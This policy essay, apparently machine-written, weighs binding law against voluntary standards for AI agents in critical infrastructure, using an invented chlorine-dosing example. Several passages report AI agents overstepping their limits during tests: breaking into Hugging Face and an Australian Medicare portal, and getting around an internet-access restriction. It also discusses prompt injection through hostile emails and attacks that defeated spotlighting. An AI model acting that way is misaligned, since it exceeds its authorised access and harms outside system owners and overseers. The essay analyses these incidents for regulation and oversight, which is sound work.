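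Professionals do not always defer to AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a non-generative model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a hospital trial of an LLM that prepared patients' histories. It found no sign in physicians' notes that they had copied the LLM's assessments, though this doesn't show that they would have caught an incorrect assessment.

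On this view, a good explanation describes the action and its consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing what an action will do and whether anyone can undo it. Users should also be able to reject a whole approach, not just a single step. For the chlorine agent, the approver's screen might show the current and proposed doses, the second sensor's reading, the source of every number and the time left before the change reaches the town.

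The defence is persuasive for 20 dose proposals a day, if the operator has time to take a sample. It does not cover hundreds of commands a day or decisions within seconds. It also does not justify assuming that the operator misses only one error in ten, and the utility's earlier estimate of an overdose every 270 years depended on that figure. If the operator missed as large a share of errors as Anthropic's testers did, the interval would fall to about 32 years.

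### Requiring evidence of effective oversight

A standard that requires only "a human in the loop" can certify an operator who approves everything. It could instead require the owner to show that each of the four needs is met in practice:

| Need | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|
| Time | Requests per hour on the busiest shifts, and the measured time to reach a decision compared with the time before harm |
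| Information | A trial in which operators reach safe decisions using instruments that do not depend on the agent |
| Skill | Recent results from manual operation or a simulator, including faults the operator has not seen before |
| Authority | Records of refusals and stops, and tests of a stop switch outside the model |

Planting errors would give the most direct evidence. The owner inserts realistic harmful requests into the normal queue, ensures the controller will reject them even if the operator approves, and records how many the operator catches. The test should cover night shifts, the end of long sessions and requests with convincing reasons. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the scans of bags. Satisfaction surveys would not be an adequate substitute, given how much in control Yan's participants felt.

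If operators catch all of about 30 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten under those conditions. At one planted error a week, the test would take about seven months. Planting errors much more often could distort the result by keeping operators unusually alert, and Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a system when someone artificially increases its failures.

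The standard could then limit how much credit a safety case gives human approval. An owner who has shown a miss rate below one in ten could use that figure in the overdose calculation. An owner with no measurements would have to assume that the operator catches nothing, and compensate with tighter dose limits or a better shutdown. The owner would repeat the test after a change to the model, the screen or the number of requests, since these could alter how carefully people check.

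## Who should set the rules: the case for binding law

People who favour binding law doubt that enough owners and suppliers will pay for safety measures unless someone with legal power makes them. Measuring how many planted errors an operator catches, adding a second sensor and improving the shutdown system all take months and cost money. A utility that skips all three saves that money, and in most years nothing goes wrong.

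### Why owners and suppliers may do too little

The case for binding law begins with who suffers the harm. Suppose that a better shutdown costs the invented water utility €200,000 and removes a 2% chance of a serious overdose over the equipment's life. An overdose would cost the utility €2 million in repairs and penalties, and the townspeople €30 million in illness and lost work. The utility's expected saving is 0.02 × €2 million = €40,000, so the shutdown looks like a bad investment. If the townspeople's losses are included, the expected saving is 0.02 × €32 million = €640,000, over three times the price.

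The victims may also be outsiders. Hugging Face and the operator of the Australian Medicare portal had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. Courts can shift some of the cost back through damages, but a victim first has to show what caused the harm. That is difficult when investigators cannot reproduce an agent's behaviour, and a small utility may be unable to pay damages anyway.

The second premise is that buyers cannot judge security. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so sellers of good cars leave the market. A utility comparing two AI agents has a similar problem, because developers test their models on different attacks and a short trial without failures proves little. A supplier that spends more on resisting prompt injection may therefore be unable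 to charge more for it. However, a large bank can hire its own testers, and a trustworthy voluntary certificate could help other buyers. On its own, this premise supports compulsory disclosure better than compulsory controls.

The third premise is that competition penalises careful companies. A supplier that holds back a product for six months of testing may lose customers to one that does not. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks, and that technical work inside individual laboratories will not be enough. The premise also explains why a company might ask for a law that binds it, since it loses fewer sales by taking a safety measure if competitors have to take it too. The premise applies less to a water utility, which usually has no local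 competitor, though a limited budget can still discourage spending on safety.

Together the premises show that people will probably buy too little protection. Whether a law would do better depends on whether legislators can write workable rules and authorities can enforce them. The European Union has tried binding law on the largest scale.

### How a law can leave out the technical detail

A legislature cannot amend a statute whenever somebody finds a new way to deceive a model. The EU has dealt with the same problem in product law since 1985 by setting a goal in law, such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and having a standards body describe one way to reach it. For AI, the European Commission reviews each standard against the law before citing the standard in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

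From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets the goal. The duty therefore stays in the law, while the details of how to meet it can change.

It also gives a good deal of power to a committee, which for AI is JTC 21, run jointly by CEN and CENELEC. Hallensleben (2025), then its chair, reports in slides that about 200 experts from roughly 25 countries work directly in the committee, and more than 1,000 work at national level. Companies can nominate experts through their national bodies, so they help write the standards they will later have to meet. They know the technology best, but they have a reason to prefer requirements they already satisfy.

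### What the AI Act would require at a waterworks

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. One category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act's original definition, a safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. AI used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component.

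An agent that set the chlorine dose itself would almost certainly fall into this category, while an assistant that writes the utility's monthly maintenance summary would not. The agent that advises the operator is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger health, but the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment, if the supplier documents why the exemption applies. Paul, Weiss report that new draft Commission guidelines on classification coincided with the final text of the Act's July 2026 amendment. The Act had required such guidelines by 2 February.

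Two articles matter most for the questions in earlier sections:

- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness can include back-up plans. The system must also resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, for example by poisoning its training data or giving it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

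Prompt injection does not appear by name, but it fits the description of hostile inputs. Neither article sets a numerical performance threshold, so an operator who misses nine errors in ten might still formally comply with Article 14.

Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. If the utility builds an agent on a rented LLM and puts it into service under its own name, the utility is both provider and deployer. It then has to meet Articles 14 and 15 itself, while the LLM's developer has separate duties.

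#### When an outside assessor is needed

The EU AI Act does not currently require an outside check of AI used in critical infrastructure. Under Article 43, the provider must check its own system and sign a declaration. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine certain biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied harmonised standards, and products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside check under sector law. The Commission can extend outside assessment to AI in critical infrastructure.

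Letting suppliers assess themselves is difficult to reconcile with the premise that buyers cannot judge security, because a waterworks would have to rely on its supplier's word. National authorities can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but usually only once a system is on the market. Much therefore depends on how precise the standards are, since a supplier assessing itself against a vague standard can hardly fail.

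### Two other EU laws

The same waterworks also has to consider two cybersecurity laws that are not specific to AI:

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers, and to a lesser extent deployers | Risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, logs | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU | Secure design, security updates for normally at least five years, a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Warnings since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
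| NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health | Managing cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers; an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours | Member states had to apply national laws from October 2024, though many were late |

NIS2 binds the operator. An agent that reads outside email and advises on dosing is part of the system the utility has to secure, even though NIS2 does not mention prompt injection. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. Many of the smallest waterworks fall below the size threshold, even though they are the least able to judge an AI product.

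The Cyber Resilience Act binds the maker of the dosing controller. It also binds the maker of the agent if the utility buys the agent as a product. If the utility builds the agent only for itself, the Act does not cover it because the agent never reaches the market. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, its maker can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. The maker still has to address accuracy and robustness separately, which matters because an agent can hallucinate a dose without any security breach.

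### Late standards and a postponed law

Opponents of binding law can point to the EU's own timetable. According to the Council of the European Union's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*, JTC 21 is writing five foundational standards, which cover trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. In May 2025, Hallensleben's slides still showed most drafts opening for public comment from the third quarter of that year and having mature content by early 2026, in time for the high-risk duties in August.

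By October 2025 the work was so far behind that CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. Under this measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the usual formal vote. This saves time, but because any comments from the enquiry are held for the next version, the first edition of a standard could contain faults that reviewers have already found.

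The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date of 27 August 2025, according to a June listing in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The listing gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. National bodies collected comments until mid-July, as the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) records for Lithuania. If the original deadline of 2 August 2026 had held, suppliers would have had to satisfy Article 15 about three weeks after comments closed, without a finished standard.

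The draft covers ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on AI throughout a system's life. It is also meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a protection works. These would help a waterworks assess a prompt-injection filter installed by its supplier. When the standard appears, it will be important to check whether the final criteria include failure rates under adaptive attack.

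Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The duties for AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028.

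#### The reply

Defenders of the Act can answer that a voluntary scheme would not have produced the standards any sooner, because the same experts would have written them. NIST's voluntary control overlays have also fallen behind, and no law obliges NIST to finish them. The EU's duties, by contrast, have set dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the new timeline as fixed, although the Commission had first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The Act's general application date also stayed at 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (2026). By August 2027, each member state's authorities must have at least one regulatory sandbox running, where companies can test AI under supervision.

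The reply is sound in principle, but the delay has drawbacks. For another 16 months, suppliers can sell agents for critical infrastructure without meeting Articles 14 and 15. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private water company that installs an agent in November 2027 could keep it outside the new rules for years. The delay also meant that a supplier that had paid to meet the 2026 deadline gained nothing over one that waited, even though the law was supposed to end the penalty for being careful.

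If the cybersecurity standard appears on the forecast date, suppliers will have less than 11 months to apply it, and the Commission's review will take up part of that time. Another missed date would put lawmakers under pressure to postpone again. The Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if standards are missing or inadequate, and using that power early would be better than a second delay.

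### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. These developers have had duties since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

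CAISSI and the British institute, by contrast, need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

All developers of such models must tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them against attackers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Here too, the law sets binding duties but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

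These powers help a water utility indirectly. Its engineers can expect better documentation from the LLM's developer, and the Commission can force the developer to fix a serious weakness. But the rules for the most capable models concern harm on a European scale, and nobody at the AI Office will check how one utility has connected its agent to a pump.

### American state laws

In the United States, most of the new duties come from the states, and nearly all of them apply to the developers of large models or to those who check them:

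| Law | Who has duties | To do what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above closely similar thresholds | Much the same, plus filing details with the state and sharing the cost of oversight | 1 January 2027 |
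| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above closely similar thresholds | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and assessors that seek its approval | Set criteria for independent assessors and approve those that qualify | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells the AI audits it covers | Register with the state and remain independent of the client | 1 January 2029 |
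| Montana SB 212 | Organisations using AI that controls critical infrastructure | Write a risk management policy | April 2025 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. The main difference is that Illinois requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one.

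#### What an Illinois audit will check

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on internal controls and any important departures from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

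The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including whether it has followed its own published framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass even if its model is easy to deceive. The framework also covers only "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. An overdose that put 40 people in hospital would fall below the casualty threshold.

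The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. From what is known, the Medicare break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it.

#### California's assessors and auditors

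SB 813 does not require AI developers to undergo an assessment, judging by the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under an early version, if an approved body had certified a model, a court hearing an injury claim would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The final summary does not include that presumption, so developers have less reason to volunteer.

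AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, they must register before selling covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They also may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, and the state can remove those who break the rules. Both laws respond to the premise that buyers cannot judge security, since a certificate is worth little if they cannot judge the certifier either. Illinois will need its first auditors a year before California's register has to open.

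#### Montana's duty on operators

Montana's law is the only one in the table that binds the organisation running a critical system. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the law covers 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems. The original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

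The requirement that remains in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is weak. The operator has to write a reasonable risk policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's, but only after deploying the AI. The Act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one, and the operator doesn't have to show it to anyone. The Act names one framework as "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning 42001, and "4200" still appears in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

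The Act also exempts technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or make recommendations, if an acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content. Commercial LLMs normally have one. A Montana waterworks could probably use the chlorine agent as an adviser without any duty under the Act, but it would need a policy for a predictive model that controlled the pump.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

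On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the request to the incidents in which agents entered outside systems during tests. Lehane wants common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting. Duties would depend on both what a model can do and the computing power used to train it, and would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state legislation, including the New York and Illinois laws and both California bills in the table.

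OpenAI has a commercial interest in binding rules, since a large company can afford audits that would strain a smaller rival. When it earlier asked for stricter rules in California, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that preventing a catastrophe may be only part of its intention. OpenAI's proposal to exempt start-ups and small developers answers some of that suspicion, and the company would itself be open to inspection. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that the federal request resembles the European system that Brussels had just agreed to scale back.

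A proposal from OpenAI would fill the gap in the Illinois definition. Developers would promptly notify affected organisations in writing when a model under development or evaluation gets around the organisations' security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps not the Medicare portal incident, where the agent was doing a research task for OpenAI and was not obviously being tested. A rule for critical systems should apply regardless of how the developer was using the agent.

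The proposal places no duties on utilities, hospitals or other operators. Even if Congress adopted all of it, a waterworks could still connect a well-tested model to a pump without a second sensor or a shutdown mechanism, unless its regulator objected.

### Britain

Britain has no general AI law. Its policy since a 2023 white paper has been that existing regulators should apply shared principles, such as safety and accountability, within their own sectors. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill to create them by autumn 2026.

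British operators of essential services already have legal duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require them to take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents. The regulations cover water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend them to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. A large British water company must therefore secure its dosing system, including any agent connected to it, while the agent's developer has only the voluntary AI security code to follow.

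## Who should set the rules: the case for voluntary standards

Supporters of voluntary standards accept that utilities and their suppliers need rules, but think developers can follow a code instead of a law. They want engineers to write the code, careful companies to adopt it early, and customers, insurers and judges to make ignoring it expensive for everyone else. The US federal government has mostly taken this approach, so most of the evidence comes from its experience.

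### Why let industry go first?

The first argument for voluntary standards is that companies can revise them faster than legislatures can revise laws. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had required AI agents in waterworks to mark untrusted text, and had accepted a good score on a fixed list of attacks as proof that the marking worked. Spotlighting could have passed that test, but in 2025 Nasr and colleagues defeated it with adapted attacks. Suppliers would still have had to run the misleading test until the legislature changed the law, while a company that had chosen its own test could have replaced it within days.

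Bad practice can also become entrenched. In 2003 Bill Burr of NIST wrote guidance that encouraged organisations to make people change their passwords regularly. Many users just added a digit to the old password, and attackers could guess the new one. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, and Burr said he regretted it, but by then auditors and the payment-card industry had built the original advice into their own requirements. This supports people who fear early rules, but it also counts a little against them, because the guidance was voluntary for most of the organisations that followed it.

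Another argument for voluntary standards is that many of the people who know how these models fail work for the companies that build them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and scientific progress. Nobody could have written today's aviation rules then, so aviation is a good argument for rules that develop with experience. But some of its early rules were binding. Congress introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft in 1926, partly because the industry wanted them.

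Courts can turn good practice into something close to a duty. In 1928 two American tugs each lost a coal barge in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an appeal court held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A published standard makes such a claim easier to win. If respected guidance recommended checking every hand test against a second sensor, a utility that skipped the check would have to justify that in court. Ohio instead rewards businesses that follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, by giving them a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches, under a law in force since 2018.

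Existing product-liability law is a slow way to hold developers accountable, because courts act only after somebody has suffered harm. It is still part of the federal plan. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the president's AI task force, has pointed to it as one option, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### The federal approach in 2026

The declaration from February's international AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reports. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said at the summit that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector. Voluntary rules for AI developers can therefore exist alongside binding rules for the hospitals or airlines that use their models.

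#### The June order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for what AI models can do in a cyberattack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

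Developers can ask whether a model they are building would qualify. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

An earlier draft allowed a longer period of access, up to 90 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. Senator Bernie Sanders said the final version did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called its voluntary nature a "fiction" and expected officials to use it to gain more control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed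 the order, according to Fortune (2026).

*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it. Smaller laboratories were unhappy, according to the headline of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's article defends some secrecy because the tests may reveal methods of attack that a government wants to keep secret. That is a fair reason to withhold the test questions but a weaker one to withhold the procedure, since developers outside the talks cannot prepare for rules they have not seen.

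A hospital could learn little about its own risk even from a published score, because a model that is poor at hacking may still follow instructions in a hostile email. Other parts of the order help operators more directly. Agencies must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. They must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The water utility might learn of a flaw in its dosing controller through the clearinghouse, but it would still have to install the patch.

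#### The White House Accord

The one-page Accord of 29 September is a promise by Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, under which each company will have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
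2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers address a weakness in the July incident. Staff at OpenAI saw warnings and let the tests continue, and a separate team that reported to the board might have stopped them. But the signatories have promised to control only their own models, and their promises don't cover how a customer connects a model to a pump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and that far more companies deploy models than train them. None of the companies that only deploy models has signed.

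The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. After a meeting that day, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the Accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft". The dates at least let outsiders see whether a company is late.

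#### Standards for agents and a task force

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three areas of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. NIST also planned listening sessions on what holds back AI in particular sectors. The initiative commits NIST to this work, but nobody has to use the results, such as the October tenets on agent identity.

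The Super Intelligence Force, the task force Kupor helps to lead, has a broader job. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish, until about 12 February 2027. It has commissioned the president's science and technology council to assess risks in three areas, one of which combines cybersecurity with critical infrastructure protection. Its own review covers subjects including energy, transport and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

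The Force may recommend legislation. Its reported charter includes whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. It must also consider the harm that excessive regulation could do. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning to laboratories that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Kupor has said that the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims independently, which would go further than the Accord.

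| Measure | What somebody has agreed to do | What a hospital or grid operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Agencies run the benchmark and offer help with cyber defence; developers may take part | Judge whether a model suits its own work, without the classified results |
| White House Accord | Six companies monitor their own models and hire auditors | Set the agent's permissions and limits, train staff and keep a fallback |
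| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST supports standards, protocols and research | Choose a standard, adapt it and demand it from suppliers |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials report to the president in February 2027 | Manage without its findings until then, and without any duty or protection unless somebody acts on them |

### Contracts, certificates and insurance

Private parties can fill some of these gaps by making a standard the price of doing business.

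#### Conditions of purchase

In 2004 the big card companies combined their security rules into one standard, PCI DSS. Shops have to follow it under the contracts that let them take card payments, and can face financial penalties if they break it. The system works because a shop that can no longer take cards loses much of its trade. Nevada made the standard compulsory by state law in 2009.

Governments have similar power over AI suppliers because they buy so much. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes an order that limits federal agencies to LLMs that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Purchasing rules like this can influence model developers without a new statute. But these three conditions don't address security, so a model could meet all of them and still follow instructions hidden in an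 email.

If 300 small waterworks issued a joint tender, they could demand results from tests in which attackers adapted to the product, a month's warning before any change of model, and the right to keep the old version for a year. They would split the cost of writing these terms, so each utility would pay little.

#### Certificates for agents

A certificate saves buyers from repeating the same tests. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, safety and reliability. Certification combines an audit of the supplier's controls with technical tests of the agent. AIUC says that this gives buyers confidence and makes agents insurable, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because its business is built on both standards and insurance.

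A certifier that also has to pay for failures has a reason to be strict, so combining the two roles is less suspicious than it looks. Insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to start fires. But an agent's risk varies more from one user to another than a plug's does, because it depends on the tools and data that its owner connects. The water utility should ask which version the testers examined, how many attempts the attackers had, and in how many scenarios they succeeded, because a certificate without those details would not help with a safety case.

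#### Insurers' exclusions and conditions

Insurers can refuse to cover AI, or cover it only on certain conditions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model performs worse than expected. Cover for a chatbot's mistakes is still far from cover for physical accidents in critical systems, such as a chlorine overdose in a water supply.

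Where cover exists, it can correct the incentive described in the previous section. There, a shutdown costing €200,000 saved the utility only €40,000 on average, because the townspeople bore most of the loss. Suppose that courts would make the utility compensate them, and that an insurer covers the claims. The shutdown then saves the insurer

*0.02 × €30 million = €600,000*

If the insurer passes on half of this as lower premiums, the utility saves €340,000 over the equipment's life and has a good reason to buy the shutdown.

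An exclusion works less well. The utility would have to pay the €30 million itself, which ought to make it careful, but it would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. Once a claim is large enough to bankrupt the utility, a larger one gives it no further reason to spend money on safety. Insurers may still prefer to exclude AI because they have few past losses from which to set a price. They also fear many claims at once, as would happen if a single email deceived the same agent at a thousand utilities.

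### Promises that nobody can enforce

The main objection to voluntary standards is that companies can water down, break or withdraw their promises. The Accord could be watered down because it names no standard to audit against. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do. A filter designed to stop half of all attacks would pass if it stopped half.

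Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, and the minimum standards due in January may help. But the auditors are due a month earlier, so they may begin before anyone has agreed what to check. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own, and whether they will publish any of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

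Anthropic is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a promise. It had pledged to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Supporters of binding law expect competition to weaken voluntary commitments in this way. Anthropic kept the promise while that was easy and was free to change it without anyone's permission when keeping it might have become harder.

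Disclosure has also been slow, for different reasons. Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins for months, so a duty to report them would not have helped unless the company also had a duty to look for them. OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for at least four weeks before it told the Australian government, a delay that a legal deadline could have shortened.

#### What the laboratories did stop

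Defenders of voluntary measures can reply that laboratories accepted delays to their work in 2026 without a court order. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

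These decisions are good evidence that a company can put safety ahead of its schedule, at least while the public is watching. They are weaker evidence that it will do so before anything goes wrong, because the pauses followed break-ins or attempts to get around controls. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, and a pause in training does not protect a hospital that already uses an older model.

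Laws can change too. After the EU postponed its high-risk duties, those rules bound suppliers in critical infrastructure no more than the Accord does. But the EU had to pass an amending law in public, while Anthropic could change its policy alone.

A public promise also has some legal effect. US consumer law prohibits deceptive practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that advertised controls it did not have. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

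Stronger voluntary cooperation creates a legal risk, because competitors who jointly agree to delay a dangerous product could look like a cartel. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Congress could protect such cooperation by statute, and companies may need that protection to restrain themselves together. The Accord itself says it may "make sense to codify" its steps as the technology develops.

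### How nuclear operators policed themselves

The American nuclear industry is probably the best example of self-regulation that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to inspect each site about every two years. The teams watch people work, compare the plant with best practice elsewhere and give it a confidential rating.

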